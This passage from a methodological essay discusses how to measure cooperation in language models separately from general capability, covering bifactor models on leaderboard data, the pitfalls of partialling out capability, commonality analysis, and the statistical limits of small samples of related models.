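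The paper reports an omega hierarchical of 0.94. This can be higher than 65.6 per cent because it describes the sum of the tests, in which much of their individual variance averages out. But 0.94 looks too high for a simple sum. The twelve squared loadings add up to 7.87, so the loadings add up to at most √(12 × 7.87), or 9.72. The general factor therefore contributes at most 94.4 units of variance to the sum. The sum's total variance, calculated from the published correlations, is about 108, so omega hierarchical is at most about 0.87. Ilić and Gignac may have used a different version of the formula. The difference matters mainly for their comparison with people, for whom they cite values in the mid-to-high 0.80s.

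Either figure means that the average of these twelve tests is a good measure of whatever they share. All twelve test reasoning, reading or knowledge, and Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this narrow selection may make the general factor look stronger. They also settled on the final structure after others had failed on the same data, so it needs to be confirmed on new language models.

### Six structures on one leaderboard

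Hardy and colleagues compared more structures on more data. Before regressing latent capability on model size, they searched for the factor model that best fit 4,287 entries on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Fitting thousands of questions at once would have been impractical, so they planned 400 rounds, each with a new random sample of questions from the six benchmarks.

In each round they fitted six structures. The simplest had a single general factor. Two had a separate factor for each benchmark, uncorrelated in one and free to correlate in the other. The remaining three were a higher-order model, a bifactor model, and a bifactor model whose group factors could correlate with one another.

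The correlated bifactor model fitted the correlations best, but it was poor at predicting answers that Hardy and colleagues had left out of the fitting. They measured prediction with the AUC, the probability that a statistical model assigns a randomly chosen correct answer a higher chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The median was 0.58 for the correlated bifactor model and 0.91 for the ordinary bifactor model, which they chose for the rest of their analysis.

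Choosing the bifactor model means weighing several criteria. The model with six uncorrelated factors and no general factor had a median AUC of 0.90, so prediction alone hardly favours the bifactor model. But the six-factor model can't explain why scores on different benchmarks correlate. The bifactor model misses most of the conventional thresholds for good fit. Hardy and colleagues reply that those thresholds come from studies with a few hundred participants and fewer than 30 questions, and that small faults affect measured fit more in a table of this size.

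Scores on the group factors were much less reliable than scores on g. In held-out data, median reliability was 0.85 for g, 0.68 for instruction following, 0.62 for mathematics, and between 0.25 and 0.29 for the other four benchmarks. The MMLU-Pro factor had a reliability of 0.72 when factors were allowed to correlate and there was no separate g, but 0.29 when g was a separate factor. Most of what MMLU-Pro measured consistently was therefore general capability, and a cooperation factor could lose as much reliability when g is separated from it.

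### Why bifactor models tend to fit best

A bifactor model fits any dataset at least as well as the corresponding higher-order model, because every higher-order model is a bifactor model with restrictions. The difference in flexibility grows with the number of questions. For ten questions from each of six benchmarks, a higher-order model has 66 loadings and a bifactor model has 120.

The bifactor model's extra loadings can absorb patterns unrelated to a general factor. Two questions may share a reading passage or an answer format, or depend slightly on a second skill. In *The limitations of model fit in comparing the bi-factor versus higher-order models of human cognitive ability structure* (2013), Murray and Johnson simulated data with small complications like these, which neither model included. The fit comparison was biased towards the bifactor model, and they concluded that researchers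 shouldn't use fit to choose between the two.

Penalising a model for each extra loading only partly solves the problem, because the number of parameters understates how flexible a bifactor model is. Bonifay and Cai (2017), in *On the Complexity of Item Response Theory Models*, fitted several models to 1,000 sets of randomly generated answers. The bifactor model and an exploratory factor model, which doesn't assign questions to factors in advance, tended to fit well regardless of the data. Two models of a different kind, with the same number of parameters, did not.

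Hardy and colleagues measured this flexibility in their data by randomly reassigning questions to benchmarks, keeping the number of questions per benchmark the same, and fitting the structures again. Group factors for random collections of questions should explain very little. The table shows average values of the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit and has a conventional threshold of 0.95. The values for shuffled labels are calculated from the differences they report.

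| Structure | Fit with true labels | Fit with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, uncorrelated factors | 0.344 | 0.113 |
| One general factor | 0.760 | Not applicable |
| Higher-order | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Correlated factors | 0.804 | 0.779 |
| Bifactor | 0.843 | 0.797 |
| Bifactor with correlated group factors | 0.886 | 0.869 |

With shuffled labels, the bifactor model fits almost as well as the higher-order model with true labels. The bifactor model's advantage over a single general factor is 0.083 with true labels and 0.037 with shuffled ones, so nearly half of the improvement comes from the model's flexibility rather than from the benchmarks. For the correlated bifactor model, the proportion is 87 per cent.

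The benchmarks form real groups, since every structure fits worse when the labels are wrong. But the first column alone makes the case for benchmark-specific factors look about twice as strong as it is. A cooperation study could run the same check by shuffling which tests it counts as cooperation tests, then credit its cooperation factor only with the improvement in fit that disappears.

The check is less informative about the general factor, because that factor remains when the labels are shuffled. Hardy and colleagues note that bifactor models tend to exaggerate general factors in human data, and that nobody has established whether they also do this in language-model data.

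### An instruction-following factor

The clearest group factor in the study is for IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark. Hardy and colleagues related each factor to the number of parameters and to labels describing how developers had prepared the entry. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 on the general factor but a change of −0.08 on the instruction-following factor.

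Tuning had the opposite pattern. Entries that used a chat template, a fixed conversation format that usually accompanies instruction tuning, scored 1.82 higher on the instruction-following factor and 0.22 lower on the general one. The first difference was very stable across samples of questions. But after controlling for the template, entries labelled as chat models scored 0.84 lower on the instruction-following factor. Entries often had both the template and the chat label, so neither coefficient gives the full effect of turning a base model into a chat model.

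This is a useful precedent for cooperation research because it shows that a factor model can identify a group of questions on which training choices matter a great deal and model size hardly matters. A cooperative disposition might show the same pattern if developers instil it late in training. However, the evidence is observational, and the people who submitted the entries supplied the labels.

The gains may also come with losses on other tasks. Entries with a chat template were 1.03 lower on the factor for MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning about long stories. Federiakin found a similar pattern among 1,543 entries on the same version of the leaderboard, where IFEval and MuSR had a negative residual correlation after a single general factor was accounted for (−0.16 with raw scores and −0.11 with scores corrected for guessing). Both studies used the same leaderboard, so Federiakin's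 result isn't independent confirmation.

Federiakin's other residual correlations were less stable. The analysis of raw scores included five and the analysis of corrected scores included four, but only two pairs of benchmarks appeared in both. The correction changed only how the leaderboard converted the language models' answers into scores. Small group factors may therefore depend on scoring rules, which is a particular concern for games that researchers can score in several reasonable ways.

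### Judging factors by prediction

Another way to limit a flexible model is to penalise it for relying on anything except the general factor. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, did this with 65 language models from 26 organisations, tested on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. The probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with

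z = α(g + K₁s₁ + K₂s₂ − δ).

The language model's general capability is g, and s₁ and s₂ are its positions on two further factors. Each question has a difficulty δ, a sensitivity α, and loadings K₁ and K₂ on these factors. The fitting procedure finds the loadings, and a question may depend on both extra factors, whereas in a standard bifactor model the analyst assigns questions to groups.

The penalty scores each prediction twice, once from the full equation and once with the two extra factors removed. The procedure maximises a weighted sum of the two scores, which discourages using the extra factors to predict what g could predict alone. This pulls the result towards a one-factor model and makes it more stable when data are scarce.

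Krumdick and colleagues judged the model with extra factors by how well it predicted a new language model's scores on tasks it hadn't yet taken. After 16 well-chosen questions, the average error across 112 such tasks was below 7 percentage points, about the same as with a one-factor model. With 128 questions, the model with extra factors had the smaller error on every task. So language models differ in consistent ways beyond g, but measuring those differences takes many answers. A single component explained almost 70 per cent of the variance in the scores, close to the share that Ilić and Gignac found with different language models and tests.

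Predicting new results is a harder test than fit, because a factor that only absorbs noise won't help predict answers that weren't used to fit the model. If a cooperation factor survived the penalty, that would be good evidence that it is more than a by-product of flexibility, but the penalty could also shrink a real but small factor to almost nothing. Krumdick and colleagues mostly used short questions with clear right answers and suggest that extended dialogue may draw on other abilities, so we can't assume that any of their factors covers negotiation.

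### What a bifactor study of cooperation would need

No published bifactor model appears to cover cooperation or negotiation scores across language models. The studies above show that the method works on large tables of capability questions. It is still unknown whether cooperation games share anything beyond general capability, but a study could address this with mostly existing tests.

A bifactor model of cooperation would need at least three capability tests to define g, covering different subjects so that g doesn't become a mathematics factor. It would also need at least three tests of instruction following, because all the cooperation tests described so far depend on obeying rules and formats, and Hardy and colleagues' results show that this ability varies separately from g. If instruction following had no factor of its own, it could produce a convincing but false cooperation factor.

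The cooperation tests need the most careful selection. Three versions of the prisoner's dilemma with similar prompts would form a group factor specific to that game and prompt style. Two nearly identical games, like Kumar and colleagues' common-pool games, could dominate whatever factor they belong to. A better set would have at least three bargaining tasks and three contribution games, with different wording and payoffs. The analyst could then compare a model with one cooperation factor for all the tasks against a model with separate factors for bargaining and contributing. If the model with separate factors fitted clearly better and those factors were only weakly correlated, a single cooperation score would have no statistical basis.

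Scoring would have to reflect cooperation rather than winning. Bargaining tasks should count a deal only where it benefits both sides, and the prompts in contribution games shouldn't tell the language model to maximise its own points. Each language model should take every test with the same settings, including whether its reasoning mode is on. Repeated runs would let the analyst separate random error from effects specific to each game, which isn't possible with a single score per game.

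Researchers should choose the factor structure before seeing the results and compare it with a higher-order model, a single-factor model and a version with shuffled labels. They should report omega hierarchical for the summed cooperation score (the share of its variance due to the cooperation factor) and the reliability of each language model's position on that factor. A more demanding check would be to estimate the factor from some of the games and test whether adding it to g and instruction following improves predictions for a held-out game.

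The tests described here would give each model at least twelve scores, fewer than the 38 games in Affonso. Finding enough models is harder, because the leaderboard studies had hundreds or thousands of language models, while existing cooperation studies have at most a few dozen, many of them related.

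## Whether removing general capability removes real cooperative skill

Regression residuals and the cooperation factor in a bifactor model are both uncorrelated with capability by construction. If cooperating well depends on reasoning, both methods cause what statisticians call overcorrection by removing part of the cooperative skill along with whatever else capability adds to the score.

### Cooperation as a kind of reasoning

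*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* lists four kinds of capability that help agents cooperate: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms and formal rules. It describes these capabilities as mostly cognitive skills.

One of its examples shows how much can depend on a single inference. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Column does better with C whatever Row does. Row gains 1 if they both choose the same problem, loses 0.1 if it works alone on C, and gets nothing if it works alone on D. If Row thinks Column will choose C with probability p, then C is worth p − 0.1(1 − p) to Row and D is worth 1 − p, so Row should choose C only if p is above about 0.52.

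If Row can't tell what Column wants, it may reasonably choose D. Row then gets 0 and Column gets 0.5, when both could have had 1. If Row works out Column's preferences, it knows that Column will choose C and also chooses C. Row is equally willing to collaborate in both cases, and only its understanding of Column differs.

The other capabilities also require reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can secure cooperation by committing to cooperate if and only if the other player does, but it has to formulate that condition and check whether the other player has met it. Two agents that already cooperate can learn from experience that their arrangement works, but they may have to imagine an untried arrangement before they can reach it. Agents may also need to reason about what others believe about their own beliefs, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* cites evidence that people can follow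 at least seven levels of such nested beliefs.

General benchmarks reward many of the abilities that cooperation requires, such as keeping track of facts, following conditions and drawing inferences. According to the overcorrection objection, partialling out general capability therefore removes the part of a cooperation score that reflects the model's ability to understand a partner, spot a joint gain and remember what it has promised. What remains may be measurement error and habits, such as how quickly the model concedes and how politely it refuses. Those habits can matter, but few people would call them cooperative skill.

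Smith and colleagues' contest shows how hard it is to treat capability only as a nuisance. They gave every entrant the same underlying language model, partly so that differences in model capability would not distort the comparison. But they also labelled each scenario in advance with the abilities it would require, including calculation as well as persuasion and negotiation. They attribute many failures, such as losing sight of the goal, to limits of the underlying model. By their definition, an agent that misses mutual gains because of such limits lacks cooperative intelligence.

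The objection has limits, because some cooperation requires little explicit reasoning. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* counts behaviour adapted to a partner through practice or evolution as a form of understanding, and gives the example of a sports team that coordinates by intuition after long training. Reasoning can also undermine cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, defecting is best in the last round, so cooperating in the round before can't encourage the other player to cooperate later, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who can follow the whole argument defect from the start, while those who can follow only part of it may cooperate for a while.

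### When the residual ranks the worse cooperator first

Suppose that a language model's cooperative skill is

skill = 0.8g + 0.6u,

where u is everything that contributes to the skill apart from general capability, such as a habit of asking what the other side needs. If g and u are independent and each has a variance of 1, skill has a variance of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Suppose also that the tests measure skill and g without error. Regressing skill on g removes 0.8g and leaves a residual of 0.6u, which correlates at only 0.6 with skill.

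Model P is very capable (g = 2) but slightly below average on u (u = −0.5). Its skill is 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3, and its residual is −0.3. Model Q has g = −1 and u = 1, so its skill is −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2 and its residual is +0.6. Model Q has the higher residual even though Model P is much better at cooperating.

Such reversals are common. If two normally distributed measures correlate at ρ, they rank a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. In this example, the residual correlates at 0.6 with cooperative skill, which gives a probability of 0.70, so the residual ranks the worse cooperator higher in about 30 per cent of pairs. Capability correlates at 0.8 with skill, so a perfect mathematics exam that measured only g would make this error in only about 20 per cent of pairs and would be a better way to choose a cooperative partner.

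The loss is also large when choosing from ten random models. On average, the most skilled model has a skill of about 1.54, the one with the highest capability 1.23, and the one with the highest residual 0.92.

### Three causes of one correlation

All of this assumes g is part of cooperative skill. Other causal explanations fit the same scores and lead to different conclusions about partialling out g.

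Capability may instead raise the score without being part of cooperative skill. For example, a negotiation test can require a model to read long instructions and format its offers in a particular way, neither of which would matter to a partner in ordinary use. The score is then 0.8g + 0.6u as before, but the real skill is u alone. Partialling out g is the right correction here, because the residual correlates perfectly with the skill, while the original score correlates with the skill at only 0.6.

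*The Perils of Partialling* (Lynam, Hoyle and Newman, 2006) describes a classic case of this from research on pilots. A test of mechanical ability predicted flying performance better once psychologists added a test of verbal ability to the regression. The mechanical test had written directions, so some people did badly on it because they read poorly. Controlling for verbal ability removed this source of error.

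The causal arrow may also run the other way, from cooperation to the capability measure. Training a model to work out what a partner wants could raise its Arena rating, because people vote for answers that meet their needs. Suppose that the capability measure is 0.8 × skill + 0.6v, where v is ability unrelated to cooperation, such as knowledge of physics. Regressing skill on this measure gives a residual of

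skill − 0.8(0.8 × skill + 0.6v) = 0.36 × skill − 0.48v.

Partialling out capability has now removed most of the cooperative skill, because the capability measure contained it. The residual still correlates at 0.6 with skill, but it correlates at −0.8 with v. Of two equally cooperative models, the one with more physics knowledge will have the lower residual.

The table shows what each explanation implies about Models P and Q. Their observed scores are the same throughout.

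| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Capability measure | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Cooperation score | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Residual | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| True skill if capability only inflates the score | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| True skill if capability is an ingredient | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| True skill if cooperation training raises the capability measure | 1.3 | −0.2 |

In all three cases, capability and the cooperation score correlate at 0.8. Testing more models would estimate that correlation more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is true. Two of the cases, the inflated score and the skill that partly consists of capability, have the same equation, 0.8g + 0.6u. They differ only in whether "cooperative skill" refers to the whole sum or to u, which depends on what the test requires and what a good partner needs.

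Adding more tests doesn't show which causal explanation is right either. In the six-test example, the bifactor and higher-order models fitted the data equally well, even though the cooperation factor was uncorrelated with g in the bifactor model and correlated with it at 0.87 in the higher-order model. Researchers need other evidence, such as what happens when they simplify a test's format or train a model only on cooperation.

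If cooperation training might have raised the capability measure, analysts can use benchmark scores from the base model, before it received that training. However, these scores also miss any capability the model gained from other training after that point.

Most cooperation tests probably combine inflation with real skill. In haggling, for instance, remembering a price limit helps any negotiator, while issuing offers through a special command mainly matters for the test. Let the cooperation score be 0.8g + 0.6u again, but suppose only a part, a, of the 0.8 reflects real skill, so that true skill is proportional to ag + 0.6u. True skill has a covariance of 0.8a + 0.36 with the original score and 0.6 with the standardised residual, so the original score is the better measure of skill when a is above 0.3.

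Partialling out capability improves the measure in this example only if more than five eighths of capability's contribution is spurious. This threshold is higher when capability predicts the cooperation score more closely. Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between MMLU and bargaining success, which would put the threshold at about 73 per cent. These calculations ignore measurement error, which would usually raise the threshold further.

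### What partialling does to psychological measures

Psychologists have debated this problem for decades. Lynam and colleagues cite an article from the 1970s in which Paul Meehl questioned whether researchers should partial out nuisance variables at all. They also quote Miller and Chapman's 2001 critique of studies that adjust for differences between existing groups, such as patients and healthy people. Miller and Chapman argue that if the adjustment variable is related to group membership, researchers often can't say what the adjusted group difference represents.

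Lynam and colleagues tested how much partialling changes a measure, using data from 696 men in a minimum-security prison. Of these, 332 answered a questionnaire about two kinds of aggression. Proactive aggression is unprovoked and aims at some gain, such as using force to get money. Reactive aggression is a response to a threat or provocation. Both scales had a reliability of 0.89, and they correlated at 0.80.

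The researchers related each scale to 14 other measures of personality and psychopathy, both before and after partialling each scale from the other. They compared the patterns with a coefficient that equals 1 when two patterns are identical. The two original scales had almost the same pattern, with a coefficient of 0.98. The original and partialled versions of proactive aggression had a coefficient of only 0.41.

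Men with higher proactive aggression scores were more fearless, but this relationship disappeared after partialling. Coldheartedness was not significantly related to the original proactive scale but had a clear positive relationship with the partialled one. A researcher could easily have concluded that proactive aggression goes with coldheartedness, although this was true only of the partialled version.

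The correlation between two measures is a poor guide to how much partialling will change them. Lynam and colleagues also examined the two parts of a standard psychopathy checklist, one covering selfish and callous traits and the other an impulsive, antisocial lifestyle. The parts correlated at 0.50. After each was partialled from the other, the antisocial part's relationships with other measures barely changed (a similarity of 0.98 to the original pattern), but the callous part's changed greatly (0.20).

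Measures that combine several abilities are especially vulnerable, because partialling out general capability may remove some of those abilities and leave others intact. If a bargaining composite reflects both arithmetic and stubbornness, for example, partialling could easily remove most of the arithmetic, and the model with the highest residual might simply be the one that refuses to lower its price.

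Experts can't reliably anticipate these changes. In a later study with a nearly identical title, *Perils of partialing*, experts predicted how partialled measures of related conditions, such as anxiety and depression, would correlate with basic personality traits, and their predictions were poor overall. Cooperation tests for language models are much newer than measures of depression, so researchers have even less basis for guessing what the residuals from those tests measure.

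In *The Questionable Practice of Partialing to Refine Scores*, Hoyle, Lynam and colleagues (2023) conclude from a review and two simulations that partialling is ill-advised except in rare cases. They recommend defining and measuring traits so that partialling is unnecessary. For cooperation, this would mean designing tests that don't require unrelated abilities.

Lynam and colleagues (2006) are less categorical. They accept partialling when a researcher only wants to know how much a scale adds to a prediction. They also think the results are fairly easy to interpret when the measures are reliable, each covers one narrow trait, and the correlations between them are weak or moderate. Few cooperation scores meet these conditions. Negotiation, for example, draws on several abilities, and some of its correlations with capability are high.

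Their advice on reporting applies to cooperation research whichever view is right. Researchers should decide whether a conclusion concerns the original score or the residual, and report results for both. Otherwise, a paper might say that its cooperation measure predicts teamwork and is independent of capability, when only the original score predicts teamwork and only the residual is independent of capability.

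### Emotional intelligence as a comparison

Research on emotional intelligence offers an alternative to treating g as contamination. Some psychologists study emotional intelligence as an ability and test how well people recognise, understand and manage emotions. Scores on these tests correlate with scores on other mental tests, so critics could ask whether emotional intelligence is just general intelligence applied to feelings.

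In a 2014 study of 688 students, MacCann and colleagues compared several factor models and concluded that emotional intelligence is one of the broad abilities that make up intelligence. In their preferred model, it sits below the general factor, at the same level as quantitative reasoning and visual-spatial ability. General intelligence contributes to emotional intelligence in this model, and researchers don't have to remove that contribution before calling emotional intelligence an ability.

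The 2014 study relied on one commercial test that other psychologists had criticised. *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren, 2019) repeated the analysis with 830 people and freely available tests. In one of these tests, people looked at photographs of eyes and chose the emotion each person was feeling. The emotional tests correlated on average 0.50 with one another and 0.38 with tests of reasoning.

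Emotional intelligence had a loading of 0.70 on the general factor, and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had a loading of 0.74. General intelligence therefore accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in emotional intelligence and 55 per cent in fluid intelligence. Sharing about half its variance with general intelligence doesn't disqualify emotional intelligence as a skill, any more than it disqualifies fluid intelligence. The same could be true of cooperative skill.

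The evidence for this structure is weaker than the loadings make it appear. A model with no general factor, in which five narrower abilities correlated freely, fitted just as well. Evans and colleagues preferred the hierarchy because it matched existing theory. They also had to set the unexplained variance of verbal reasoning to zero, which makes the general factor identical to verbal reasoning in this model. Their bifactor models didn't produce a usable solution.

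Another study, *How multidimensional is emotional intelligence*, did remove general ability, which it defined using tests of fluid intelligence. The remaining parts of the emotional abilities still predicted outcomes. For example, recognising emotions and regulating them predicted students' grades in opposite directions, even with fluid intelligence and five broad personality traits controlled for. But only emotion regulation had enough reliable variance beyond general ability to justify a separate score for each person. Cooperation residuals might likewise be informative about a group of models but too imprecise to judge any one of them.

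Both studies tested people. If cooperation tests overlap with capability tests as much as the language-model benchmarks that Ilić and Gignac analysed overlap with one another, the reliable variance left after partialling would be smaller than it was in the emotional intelligence data.

### Choosing a score to fit the question

Partialling out general capability has good uses even if reasoning is part of cooperative skill. One is to find out whether cooperation is advancing faster than general capability. In the example where skill is 0.8g + 0.6u, a new model with g = 3 and u = 0 has a skill of 2.4. It would be a better partner than Model P, but its residual is zero. That is the correct result for this purpose, because its developer has not improved cooperation beyond what general progress would bring.

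The distinction matters when deciding which research to fund. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* warns that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to the ability to coerce. A funder may therefore prefer to fund training methods that raise u over a larger model that gets better at both cooperation and coercion. Using residuals also guards against the safetywashing that Ren and colleagues describe.

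To measure progress, the analyst has to estimate the regression line from older models and keep it fixed for newer ones. Fitting a new line to each generation would hide any improvement in cooperation across that whole generation. But new models are often more capable than any of those used to fit the line, and the prediction then depends on the relationship staying linear beyond the range of the data.

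The original score is more useful than the residual for choosing a model to deploy. Between Models P and Q, P is the better choice if capability is part of cooperative skill. If an artificial format inflates the original score, testing both models in the format the buyer will use gives more direct evidence than subtracting a predicted score.

The case for adjusting for capability also depends on whether researchers want to measure a skill or a disposition. If some weak models contribute only because they fail to identify the option to free-ride, the adjustment might measure disposition more fairly.

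Such an adjustment can also make selfish behaviour look cooperative. In the invented table of six models at the start, Model A contributes 60 per cent of its points to the public good and Model F contributes 50 per cent. More capable models in the table tend to give less, so the regression on mathematics scores predicts about 66 per cent for A and 34 per cent for F. F's residual is therefore +16 and A's is −6, although F gives less. If F understands the game and knowingly keeps half its points, it isn't generous just because other capable models keep even more.

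### Reporting what is unique and what is shared

Commonality analysis divides the variance in an outcome that capability and cooperation together explain into three parts: what only capability explains, what only cooperation explains, and what either could explain. This avoids assigning the overlap to either one.

The method requires three regressions. For example, if the outcome is how well teams of language models complete a task, capability alone might explain 0.50 of the variance, cooperation alone 0.45, and both together 0.55.

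| Part of the explained variance | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to cooperation | 0.55 − 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Unique to capability | 0.55 − 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Shared | 0.50 + 0.45 − 0.55 | 0.40 |

An analyst could correctly report that cooperation explains 5 per cent of the variance, after partialling out capability, or 45 per cent, using the simple correlation. The difference is the 40 per cent that cooperation shares with capability. If capability merely inflates the cooperation score, the shared part is not evidence about cooperation. But if capability is an ingredient of cooperative skill, much of the shared part may reflect teams that succeed because their members reason well about one another. Commonality analysis shows how large the shared part is, but not which explanation is right.

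The shared part can be negative. In the earlier example of suppression, the game score had no correlation with report quality, while capability correlated at 0.5 with both. Capability alone explains 0.25 of the variance in quality, the game score alone explains none, and together they explain 0.33. The shared part is therefore 0.25 + 0 − 0.33, or −0.08. Variance can't be negative, so analysts should treat a negative shared part as a sign of suppression and examine how the predictors are related.

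Error in the capability measure also distorts these shares. In the earlier example, where only g linked cooperation to teamwork, cooperation would still have a unique share of 0.03 after controlling for a capability measure with a reliability of 0.8. A reported share of 0.05 is therefore only weak evidence that cooperation contributes anything beyond general capability.

Small samples make such a share even harder to interpret. With 25 models, the number in Affonso's study, a unique share of 0.05 would not be statistically significant in this example, because the F statistic would be about 2.4 and would have to exceed 4.3. Even that calculation assumes the 25 models are independent observations.

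## What few models from related families can show

Affonso tested 25 models, and many studies of cooperation test fewer than ten. With so few models, chance alone can produce or hide a large correlation. Many of the models are also related, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent models would.

### A correlation from eight models

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.16 between capability and group performance across eight models, and concludes that capability does not predict cooperation. The p value of 0.71 means that a correlation at least this far from zero would occur 71 per cent of the time if the true correlation were zero, but it doesn't show that the true correlation is close to zero.

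A confidence interval gives the range of true correlations that are reasonably compatible with the data. The usual method converts the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) in a sample of n models. Here z is 0.161 and its standard error is 0.447. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives −0.715 to 1.038, and converting back to correlations gives −0.61 to 0.78. The study is therefore compatible with capability strongly reducing cooperation, strongly increasing it, or having no effect.

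The table shows how these limits change with the number of models, assuming that the models are independent.

| Number of models | Smallest correlation with p below 0.05 | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.32 to 0.89 |
| 17 | 0.48 | 0.03 to 0.79 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.13 to 0.75 |
| 41 | 0.31 | 0.23 to 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of eight models would find a significant result only about a quarter of the time. When it did, the reported correlation would be at least 0.71, so significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate the correlation. Showing that a correlation is negligible takes many more models. Even if the observed correlation were zero, a study would need about 97 models for its confidence interval to lie between −0.2 and 0.2.

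Even small studies can provide evidence that two correlations differ. If Zhu and colleagues' correlation of 0.93 between MMLU and bargaining success comes from nine models, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 0.99. The difference between 0.93 and the other study's 0.16 has a p value of about 0.01, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The two studies used different capability measures and very different tasks, either of which could explain the difference.

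These intervals matter only for conclusions about other models, including future ones. A company that wants to compare just eight particular models needs to account only for measurement error.

### One model can change another's residual

A model's residual depends on which other models are in the sample. In the earlier five-model example, the line predicted a cooperation score of 69 for model E, which scored 65. Without model D, which scored well above the line, the slope would fall from 0.80 to 0.67, and the prediction for E would fall to 63.9, below its actual score.

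| Model | Residual with all five models | Residual without D |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −2.0 |
| B | +5 | +6.3 |
| C | −8 | −5.4 |
| D | +9 | – |
| E | −4 | +1.1 |

Model E now appears slightly more cooperative than its capability predicts, and it overtakes A, although E's own scores haven't changed.

E also affects the line used to judge it. The size of this effect is called leverage, which for a straight line is

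1/n + (distance from the mean capability)² / (sum of all such squared distances).

E's leverage is 1/5 + 400/1,000, or 0.6. If E's cooperation score rose by 10 points, its predicted score would rise by 6 and its residual by 4. A line fitted to the other four models predicts 75 for E, which puts E 10 points below its prediction instead of 4. With 41 models the average leverage is 0.05, so this problem mostly affects very small samples and models with unusually high or low capability. Researchers can check for it by refitting the line without each model in turn and reporting the range of every residual.

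Ranking the residuals also means comparing every pair of models, which makes at least one false difference more likely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated four equally good models, which make six pairs. Testing each pair at the 5 per cent level produced at least one false difference about 19 per cent of the time.

### Factor models with too few models

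The bifactor study of cooperation outlined earlier would need at least twelve tests. Twelve tests have 66 correlations with one another, but there are only 96 scores from eight models to estimate them from. Because there are fewer models than tests, the correlation matrix is singular, meaning that some tests' scores are exact weighted sums of the others in that sample. The standard way of fitting a factor model requires inverting this matrix, which is impossible when it is singular.

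The correlation matrix for 12 tests can't be inverted with fewer than 13 models. Affonso's table has the same problem if each game is treated as a separate test, because it covers 38 games and only 25 models. Grouping the games into eight categories makes the matrix invertible but hides differences between games in the same category.

Too few models can also make unrelated tests appear to share a factor. After standardisation, scores from eight models can vary in at most seven independent directions, so seven components account for all the variance in twelve tests. The first component must account for at least a seventh of that variance, even if the scores are random numbers.

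Even when the correlation matrix isn't singular, a small sample of models makes the correlations imprecise. In the six-test example, the evidence for a cooperation factor was that the games correlated at 0.65 with one another, when general capability alone would produce 0.49. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.13, almost as large as the gap of 0.16. Reducing the standard error to 0.08, half the size of the gap, would take about 53 models. These figures are a rough guide, because a factor model combines several correlations and also has to estimate the 0.49.

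Missing scores make the estimates worse. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, but a correlation could be based on as few as five models. With five models, even a rank correlation of 0.9 has a p value of 0.08, and only perfect agreement is statistically significant. If each correlation comes from a different set of models, the correlations may also be inconsistent with one another in ways that are impossible with a complete table.

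### Why related models resemble one another

A model family is a group of models that share a developer, base model, training data or training recipe. Developers often start from an existing model and train it further, so the new model keeps much of the old one's knowledge, gaps and habits. Even models trained separately by the same developer may learn from the same examples of good answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this resemblance on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Two good models often agree because both are right, so the study counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the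 Open LLM Leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, two models agreed 6.6 percentage points more often if they shared a developer, and sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points. Models from different developers also made similar mistakes, especially if they were accurate. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models, while sharing a developer added only 2 points.

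Family labels may miss some of the resemblance between models. On HELM, one model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, though, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

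Ordinary standard errors require that models from one family differ independently in cooperation once capability is accounted for. None of this research measured cooperation, but its findings make that independence hard to assume.

Release dates create another kind of dependence. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with sparse data from a wide range of years tend to correlate more strongly, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A correlation between capability and negotiation scores among models released over several years may partly reflect other improvements developers made in that period.

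### Pseudo-replication

Pseudo-replication means counting dependent observations as if they were independent. For example, a correlation of 0.5 among eight models has a p value of 0.21. Listing each model five times gives 40 rows and the same correlation, but the p value falls to 0.001. Adding several near-copies of each model has almost the same effect.

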